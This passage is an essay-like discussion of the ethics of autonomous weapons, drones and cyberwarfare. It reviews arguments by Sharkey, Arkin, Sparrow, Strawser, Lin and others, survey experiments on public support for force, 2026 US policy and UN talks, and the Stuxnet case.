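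Technology has overtaken part of Sharkey's objection. Sharkey expected limited visual recognition in narrow circumstances within fifty years, but *Defining Autonomy*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, describes automatic target recognition as already routine in Ukraine. Modern recognition software learns from examples, so it does not need a written definition of a civilian. But recognising a tank is much easier than working out whether a man on a roof with a phone is directing artillery or calling his family. The third part of Sharkey's objection is therefore still the strongest.

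Sharkey divides proportionality into an easy problem and a hard one. The easy problem is choosing the weapon that does the least harm, for which the US military already had software called "bugsplat". In an attack near a school with 200 children, the right bomb might kill 50 of them instead of all. The hard problem is deciding whether to attack at all, which means weighing those deaths against a military advantage that no sensor can measure.

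Arkin's governor avoids part of the hard problem, because people would set the target's military importance beforehand. This works for short attacks on fixed targets. But if a robot searches for hours, the enemy may abandon the position or agree to a truce, and the value the commander set at launch will be out of date.

Sharkey adds that autonomy would worsen the moral disengagement that critics attribute to remote pilots. Arkin also worries about "numbed killing" from a distance. Peter Lee's research on Reaper crews is evidence against the claim about pilots, because long periods of watching kept those crews involved. But it may strengthen Sharkey's conclusion, since perhaps nobody would be watching when an autonomous weapon is used.

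Sharkey also objects to calling robots "ethical" or "humane". He imagines a care-home owner who lets elderly residents freeze to save money until the law forces him to install a thermostat. The thermostat is not ethical, because people made the moral decision. This is a fair criticism of Arkin's wording, and it keeps attention on the people responsible. But the thermostat does keep the residents warm, and Arkin's practical case requires only that robots bring a similar benefit by reducing unlawful deaths.

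### Why a better average may not be enough

Suppose robots did make fewer mistakes. In the invented figures below, soldiers and robots each meet 1,000 civilians at checkpoints, 100 of whom carry farm tools that resemble weapons.

| Civilians | Shot by soldiers | Shot by robots |
|---|---|---|
| 900 without tools | 9 (1%) | 0.9 (0.1%) |
| 100 with farm tools | 1 (1%) | 5 (5%) |
| All 1,000 | 10 (1%) | 5.9 (0.59%) |

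The robots kill about 40% fewer civilians than soldiers do, but they make farm workers five times as likely to die. A commander who knew this could not justify posting them on a road used mainly by farmers. Total deaths could also rise if the robots were cheap enough for the army to run twice as many checkpoints, because 2,000 encounters at a death rate of 0.59% would mean about 12 deaths. If the software mistakes a hoe for a weapon, every robot running it will repeat the error until somebody corrects it, whereas a soldier's mistake may be his alone.

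An army could still use the robots where they do better, but it needs to know how they fail as well as how often. George Lucas proposed in JME in 2011 that manufacturers measure their machines' compliance with the laws of war and rules of engagement against numerical benchmarks, and that the law hold manufacturers to standards of due care and negligence. In the example above, a benchmark that reported only the 0.59% would hide the danger to farm workers.

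### Does unnecessary risk require autonomy?

The principle of unnecessary risk forbids commanders to expose pilots to pointless danger, but it usually does not require them to prefer autonomous weapons. The crew of a remotely piloted aircraft already faces almost no danger, so removing the crew from the decision protects hardly anyone.

The difficult case arises when an enemy jams the radio link. The commander may then have to choose between a crewed jet and a weapon that finds its own target. If the weapon could meet the requirements of distinction and proportionality as well as the jet could, Strawser's principle would seem to favour using it.

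Strawser resists this step. He had already replied in "Moral Predators" that states can ban autonomous weapons and keep remote aircraft. He gave fuller reasons in a 2015 article with Duncan Purves and Ryan Jenkins. They argue that no list of rules can capture moral judgement, so a programmed machine cannot replicate it. They add that even a machine that always reached the right answer would not act for the right reasons. They compare it to a soldier without a conscience, who might kill only lawful targets and still trouble us.

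The argument about rules is weaker now that engineers train software on examples. The argument about reasons does not depend on the technology, but it is hard to see why it should outweigh many civilian lives, since a soldier's good motives do not help a villager killed by mistake.

### Responsibility and respect

Robert Sparrow, an Australian philosopher, argued in 2007 that a war is just only if someone can fairly be held responsible for the deaths in it. He thought nobody could be when an autonomous weapon kills unlawfully, because the programmer could not foresee what the machine would do, the commander could not control it, and punishing the machine would be meaningless. Sharkey makes a similar objection and adds that someone could always claim the device had been damaged or tampered with.

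Sharkey quotes a reply from the lawyers Kenneth Anderson and Matthew Waxman, who say that criminal trials are only one way to enforce the laws of war and that insisting on them could block machines that would save civilians. Sharkey answers that without accountability more civilians could be in danger.

Sparrow's responsibility gap seems narrower than he suggests. A commander who launches a weapon with a known error rate has chosen that risk and can answer for the choice, as he would for an artillery barrage. A manufacturer that skipped tests can answer for negligence. The gap is real when a weapon fails in a way nobody could reasonably have predicted, and such failures become more likely as the software becomes more complex and its surroundings more varied.

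By 2016 Sparrow thought that critics had underrated the case for autonomous targeting, at least in restricted settings. He now opposed it mainly on grounds of respect. He argued that even in war, those who kill owe their enemies a minimal recognition of their humanity, and that sending a machine to choose among them denies them that recognition. Aaron Johnson and Sidney Axinn had similarly written in JME in 2013 that a robot treats a person as an object. Sparrow conceded that the theoretical basis for opposing autonomous targeting was weaker than critics had sometimes claimed, but he thought it strong enough to support a ban.

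Jenkins and Purves published a reply the same year, although they had just written against autonomous weapons with Strawser. They argued that autonomous weapons do not differ from accepted weapons in the way Sparrow's argument requires, since a gunner who shells a map reference does not recognise the humanity of anyone there either. They added that if a machine would kill fewer civilians than soldiers would, sending the machine seems consistent with respecting those civilians. Sparrow can answer that somebody chose the gunner's target, but somebody also chooses where to send an autonomous weapon and what it may attack, so the difference looks like one of degree.

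### Weapons, policy and the UN talks in 2026

Jamming is a major cause of the slide towards autonomy that Sharkey predicted. According to CSIS, drones carry out about 80% of strike missions on both sides in Ukraine, and most depend on a radio link that the enemy can jam. A single small attack drone may need three to six people, which gives both armies another reason to automate.

The most autonomous weapon in the war appears to be Russia's V2U drone, which reportedly selects and attacks targets on its own (Tan 2026, *The Pentagon's Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don't Need an Overhaul*). CSIS says in one place that nobody has fielded complete autonomy and in another that Russia is already fielding fully autonomous systems. Neither account gives the error rates that Arkin's argument depends on.

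Software that assigns targets to many weapons raises a problem that Heather Roff described in JME in 2014. She argued that the debate had focused on whether a robot could spare civilians and had neglected how armies draw up target lists. Drawing up these lists is strategic work, she argued, so handing it to a machine would undermine the chain of command. CSIS now proposes that the US definition of an autonomous weapon cover such software, although CSIS's aim is to help the United States adopt autonomy faster.

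US policy does not prohibit lethal autonomous weapons, contrary to many news reports (Congressional Research Service, *Defense Primer*, 2026). Defense Department Directive 3000.09 requires human judgement over the use of force, but the Congressional Research Service explains that this does not mean a human must be in the loop. Someone must assess the situation and decide to deploy the weapon lawfully and with appropriate care, and the weapon can then operate by itself. The person who deploys it is therefore responsible, much as Sparrow's critics would have it.

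The department last updated the directive in January 2023, the Congressional Research Service reported in April 2026. In June 2026, the White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026) ordered a new version within 90 days and a review every year. The same month, a Senate committee approved rules that stress human judgement and responsibility but largely endorse lethal autonomous weapons, according to Liang's *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules* (2026).

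The Pentagon is also building an Autonomous Warfare Command to bring its scattered drone programmes under one headquarters. Vincent (2026), in *Internal Pentagon memo sets near-term deadlines to firm up Autonomous Warfare Command*, reports that it should begin operating by 1 October 2027.

The ban that Sharkey wanted, and that Strawser treated as possible in reply, does not exist. States have discussed one under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, a UN treaty whose members decide by consensus. According to *Russia and the United States block legal rules on AI weapons* (Løvold, 2026), a clear majority at the treaty's review conference in Geneva in November 2026 backed negotiating a binding protocol by 2028. The campaign group Stop Killer Robots published its count, *98 States support a legally binding instrument on autonomous weapons*, halfway through the meeting.

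Russia refused to accept the word "negotiate". Delegates also dropped a reference to prohibitions and restrictions before the conference agreed on 21 November only to "elaborate, by consensus, an instrument", which leaves open whether any future rules will be binding. Løvold favours a treaty, but CNA's *Nations at UN talks on AI killer robots agree to more talks* (2026) also describes the agreement as watered down, and attributes this to opposition from large arms producers, including the United States and Russia.

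## Whether new weapons make war easier to start

A weapon that kills fewer people in each attack can still kill more overall if governments use it more often. This worry lies behind the threshold objection, which holds that a state will fight more often and with less cause if it loses fewer of its own people. The objection concerns *jus ad bellum*, the justice of going to war, so it applies even to a weapon that never hits a civilian.

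### The prediction and the moral conclusion

The argument has four steps:

1. New weapons reduce the number of its own people that a state expects to lose.
2. Governments hold back from war partly because they fear such losses.
3. Governments with these weapons will therefore use force more often, and for weaker reasons.
4. The extra wars would do enough harm or injustice to count against having the weapons.

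Someone can accept the argument's predictions about governments and still reject its moral conclusion. According to Di Nucci, in *Drones and the Threshold for Waging War*, Zack Beauchamp and the philosopher Julian Savulescu do this. They argue that fear of casualties also prevents just wars, such as an intervention in Rwanda during the 1994 genocide. Di Nucci accepts that some of the extra wars might be just, but asks whether they would make up for the others. He adds that counting wars would not settle this, because much of the new violence consists of targeted killings, which often do not count as wars.

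Di Nucci also doubts that saving soldiers is the main reason drones make force easier to use. In a speech in May 2013, President Obama defended drone strikes partly by arguing that sending troops could make Americans look like an occupying army and set off an international crisis. Drone strikes are also harder for journalists to cover and subject to different legal procedures. If these are the main reasons, drones could make war easier to start even without saving lives on the side that uses them.

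### Lin on robots, enhanced soldiers and "blowback"

Lin presents the objection as a paradox. If the purpose of war is peace, weapons that make war more likely defeat their own purpose. In the advance text published by the Stanford Center for Internet and Society, he cites the Confederate general Robert E. Lee's remark that it is good that war is terrible, because otherwise people might come to like it. Robots could make war less terrible for the side that has them. That side's advantage would also be temporary, because more than 40 other countries already had military robots. The race to regain it would keep tensions high.

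Lin replies that if danger to soldiers prevents wars, armies should apparently give up armour and battlefield medicine, or even fight with acid, to make war as horrible as possible. This refutes only an extreme version of the objection, because someone can believe that casualties restrain governments and still think that body armour saves more lives than are lost in any extra wars it causes. Judging each technology on this basis requires an estimate of how many extra wars it would cause, which Lin does not give.

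His other concern is "blowback", the unintended effects of military technology on civilian life. The internet and satellite navigation both grew out of military projects and changed societies that had not planned for them. Lin expects human enhancement to have a more direct effect, because enhanced soldiers return to civilian life. He defines enhancement as raising a person's abilities above the normal human range, whereas therapy restores them. Steroids are therapy for a patient with muscular dystrophy but an enhancement for a healthy athlete. He admits that the line is blurry, since a vaccine could count as either.

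At the time, the US military was funding research to let soldiers digest grass, climb walls like lizards and communicate by thought. About 23 million Americans, one adult in ten, were veterans. Lin imagines enhanced veterans using unusual strength to take jobs from other workers, memory implants to outperform other candidates at interviews, and superhuman hearing to eavesdrop undetected. He asks whether the military should have to reverse enhancements at discharge, whether a veteran could refuse, and who would pay if the treatment later made the veteran ill.

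The questions about discharge are the most useful, because a military can answer them before it enhances anyone. The forecast of large numbers of superhuman veterans is weaker, since most of the projects were at an early stage and only some soldiers would have received the enhancements. Enhancement can also be cheap and crude. Islamic State gave its fighters Captagon, an amphetamine that kept them awake and dulled pain, according to *The Ethics of Acquiring Disruptive Military Technologies*.

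Military robots could also be used at home for policing and security. A robot that can detect drugs or weapons under a person's clothes might in effect search that person without a warrant. If a security robot ran over a child, it would also raise questions of liability from which the laws of war largely shield armies. Lin regards these as problems to manage and does not call for a moratorium. He treats only the danger of more war as a possible reason not to build the technologies at all.

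### Strawser's reply

Strawser takes up the threshold objection as the sixth and last in "Moral Predators". His reply runs as follows:

1. Remote aircraft may lower the cost of war and so make a state likelier to fight an unjust one.
2. Any military advantage could do the same, so the aircraft are not a special case.
3. Nobody can yet predict such effects with confidence.
4. A commander who sends a crewed aircraft when a remote one would do as well knowingly breaks the principle of unnecessary risk.
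5. An uncertain prediction cannot justify knowingly wronging a pilot.
6. The duty to use the remote aircraft therefore stands.

*The Morality of Killing* (2012), a blog post that quotes Strawser's conclusion, accuses him of replacing the question of how war affects society with the question of what an army owes its pilots. It adds that his principle works only if the state would carry out the same attacks without the aircraft, and the objection is that it would not.

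Strawser's argument is more convincing when a commander is already fighting a just war. Putting a pilot in danger to make politicians more reluctant next time would use the pilot as a hostage. But a parliament deciding whether to buy a fleet of armed drones is not ordering anyone into danger, so the principle does not settle its decision. The parliament has to consider the wars that the fleet might encourage. Better evidence could also overturn Strawser's argument from "our present epistemic limitations".

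### Last resort and the dispute over Pakistan

Lucas thinks the danger lies in the last-resort test, which can be harder or easier to pass depending on how it is read. On a strict reading, a government must first exhaust every reasonable peaceful means, so a new weapon doesn't make the test easier to pass. On a looser reading, force need only be the least harmful option likely to work. A precise strike that risks no pilots could then pass the test while diplomats are still talking. In *From Future War to Future Peace*, Lucas (2022) returned to the fear that new technology will make wars easier to fight, examining the evidence for it in a book by Robert Latiff, a US Air Force major general.

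David Cortright, who taught peace studies at Notre Dame, debated the question in 2012 with Benjamin Wittes of the Brookings Institution and his co-author Ritika Singh. In *License to Kill*, Cortright argued that drones tempt leaders to intervene because they remove the risks of sending troops. His best evidence was a British defence ministry paper of March 2011, which called the use of force in Pakistan and Yemen "totally a function of the existence of an unmanned capability". Cortright presented this as a finding about decisions by British leaders. But the campaigns were American, and the ministry inferred a motive from the choice of drones over capable crewed aircraft. Its statement is an informed military opinion, not based on inside knowledge of why the US government acted.

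Wittes and Singh replied that the alternative to a drone strike is often a less precise attack, and that the United States was never going to leave militants in Pakistan and Yemen alone. They added that drones might permit humanitarian interventions that governments would otherwise consider too dangerous. Cortright's *Reply to Wittes and Singh*, in Cato Unbound, answered that neither bombing nor ground raids were feasible on the Afghan border, so without drones leaders would have had to try non-military means. Wittes called this naive in *The Droneless Counterfactual* and thought that without drones American involvement would probably have been "militarily messier, greater, and bloodier on both sides".

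Cortright is probably right that the United States would not have carried out many of its individual strikes in Pakistan without drones, although this cannot be tested directly. Cortright cites a New America Foundation study which found that only 38 of at least 1,400 militants killed there, or fewer than 3%, were identified as leaders. The United States did risk commandos in Pakistan to kill Osama bin Laden in 2011, but it is hard to believe that it would have done so hundreds of times for low-ranking fighters. Wittes could still be right that a large ground operation would have replaced some of the strikes.

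Another participant, the defence analyst Daniel Goure, pointed out that the United States had only a handful of drones when it invaded Afghanistan and Iraq. This shows that governments start large wars without them, but it is not much evidence about small attacks. Daniel Brunstetter and Megan Braun suggest that drones make major wars less likely and small ones much easier to start, which fits the better examples from both sides.

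### What experiments have found

Researchers have tested one link in the argument, the effect of lower expected casualties on public support. In *Drones and Support for the Use of Force* (2018), Walsh and Schulzke gave Americans a mock news story about al-Qaeda camps in Yemen. Each person read one of three versions, chosen at random, in which the United States planned to attack with drones, crewed aircraft or paratroopers, and then rated the plan on a seven-point scale. Walsh and Schulzke ran the experiment on a representative sample of 1,000 adults and again on 1,202 people recruited online.

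Support was high for all three kinds of attack. After adjusting for party, age and other characteristics, the odds of stronger support were 28% lower for paratroopers than for drones in the representative sample, and about 36% lower in the online one. A 28% reduction in the odds would, for example, lower strong support from 50% for drones to about 42% for paratroopers. Support did not differ reliably between drones and crewed aircraft, perhaps because Americans already think of air attacks as safe for their own side. This suggests that any loss of restraint began with American control of the air, before drones were used.

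Even the modest preference for drones over troops may come from the experiment's design. People who read that the government has chosen drones may imagine a different conflict, such as one where the ground is especially dangerous. McDonald and Walsh (2020), in *The Costs of Conflict and Support for the Use of Force*, therefore ran three new experiments in which the weather determined the choice of weapon. The difference in support between drones and ground troops disappeared. These experiments test the objection better because it concerns the weapon's own effect on support, but they cannot rule out a small effect.

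In *The political viability of AI on the battlefield*, Zwald, Kennedy and Ozer (2025) ran three experiments on a representative American sample. The more autonomous the machine was, the less people blamed its human operator for mistakes that killed civilians. That could remove one restraint on the use of force, unless people blame the politicians who ordered the attack instead.

Some critics think that remote weapons also raise public support by making their targets seem less than human. Lushenko (2025) notes in *Dehumanization and Public Support for Emerging Technologies on the Battlefield* that nobody had tested this claim, and describes a new experiment on Americans and Israelis to test it. In his team's earlier studies, support for drone strikes was highest among people who had learned nothing about the target's appearance or location. Secrecy about the target may therefore increase acceptance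 of killing more than the weapon does.

Most of these studies share two limits. First, *Does the public support the usage of autonomous weapons?* warns that experiments on such weapons rely heavily on American respondents and often on "terrorist" targets, which may inflate approval. The scenario about Yemen has the same weakness. Second, the studies survey voters, who do not order attacks. A president who expects to lose no troops may be tempted to attack without asking for public support, and surveys of voters cannot measure that temptation.

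### Dipert and Cook on cyberwarfare

A cyberattack can be even cheaper, and the attacker may escape blame. Dipert argues that existing law and just war theory do not straightforwardly apply to cyberattacks, for two main reasons. The rules developed around killing and physical destruction, but a cyberattack can gravely harm a country without either, for example by corrupting its banking records. The victim also may not know who attacked, and a state cannot justly strike back at an unknown enemy. Dipert doubts that treaties can control such attacks. He predicts a long "Cyber Cold War" of low-level attacks among many states, and recommends using game theory to find strategies that reduce total harm.

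Cook replies that war has always included ambiguous cases, and that these never made the just war tradition irrelevant. Blockades harm countries without necessarily destroying anything, and saboteurs have long hidden who they work for. Physical attacks can be hard to trace too. After drones and missiles hit Saudi oil facilities in 2019, Yemen's Houthi rebels claimed responsibility, but *The Ethics of Acquiring Disruptive Military Technologies* cites evidence that Iranian proxies launched the attack from Iraq.

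With cyberattacks, however, it may be unclear whether an attack happened at all. The same article lists a huge power cut in Turkey in 2015 as reportedly the work of Iranian hackers, but European grid operators investigated it and blamed overloaded transmission lines. A government that had retaliated against Iran might have been responding to a technical fault.

### Stuxnet as a test

Stuxnet, a computer worm that security researchers discovered in June 2010, is a good test of both views. It targeted particular Siemens industrial controllers at Iran's uranium enrichment plant at Natanz. It changed the speed of the centrifuges until some broke, while showing the operators normal readings. Outside analysts estimated that it destroyed about 1,000 centrifuges, and it is not known to have killed anyone.

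Cook seems right about the rules on conduct in war, which handle the case fairly well. The worm spread to roughly 100,000 computers, most of them in Iran, but its destructive code ran only where it found the right equipment. Its makers had evidently tried to limit damage to the intended target, and it harmed bystanders much less than an air raid would have.

It is harder to judge whether launching the worm was just. Iran had not attacked the countries that apparently built it, so the case for launching it depended on preventing a future nuclear weapon. A strict reading of last resort would probably rule it out while negotiations remained possible, though a looser reading might permit it as an alternative to bombing. The just war tradition clarifies this disagreement but doesn't resolve it, and the same would be true of a commando raid on the plant.

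Dipert's point about unknown attackers better fits the attack on Iran. For two years, Iran could not prove who had damaged its plant. The *New York Times* reported in 2012 that the United States and Israel were responsible, but neither government has officially acknowledged the attack. A secret attack also avoids the public declaration that *jus ad bellum* traditionally requires, and therefore the debate that might have stopped it.

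Stuxnet broke machines, so it does not test Dipert's other argument, which is about attacks that destroy nothing. The *Tallinn Manual* (2013), a study sponsored by a NATO-accredited research centre, reports that its legal experts agreed Stuxnet was a use of force but disagreed over whether it was also an "armed attack", the more serious category that would have allowed Iran to respond in self-defence.

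States have since moved towards Cook's position. In 2013, a UN group of experts from 15 countries, including the United States, Russia and China, agreed that international law applies in cyberspace. The African Union and the European Union each adopted a common position to that effect in 2024. But governments still disagree about the cases that worried Dipert. The United States said in 2012 that a cyberattack would probably count as a use of force if it caused death, injury or significant destruction. In 2019, France and the Netherlands went further and said that an attack without physical damage might also qualify.

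States also disagree about lesser intrusions. Britain said in 2018 that no separate rule of sovereignty forbids them, while France holds that breaking into its systems can violate its sovereignty. In July 2025, UN members agreed to create a permanent forum for these questions, but they have not adopted a treaty limiting cyberattacks by states, much as Dipert predicted.
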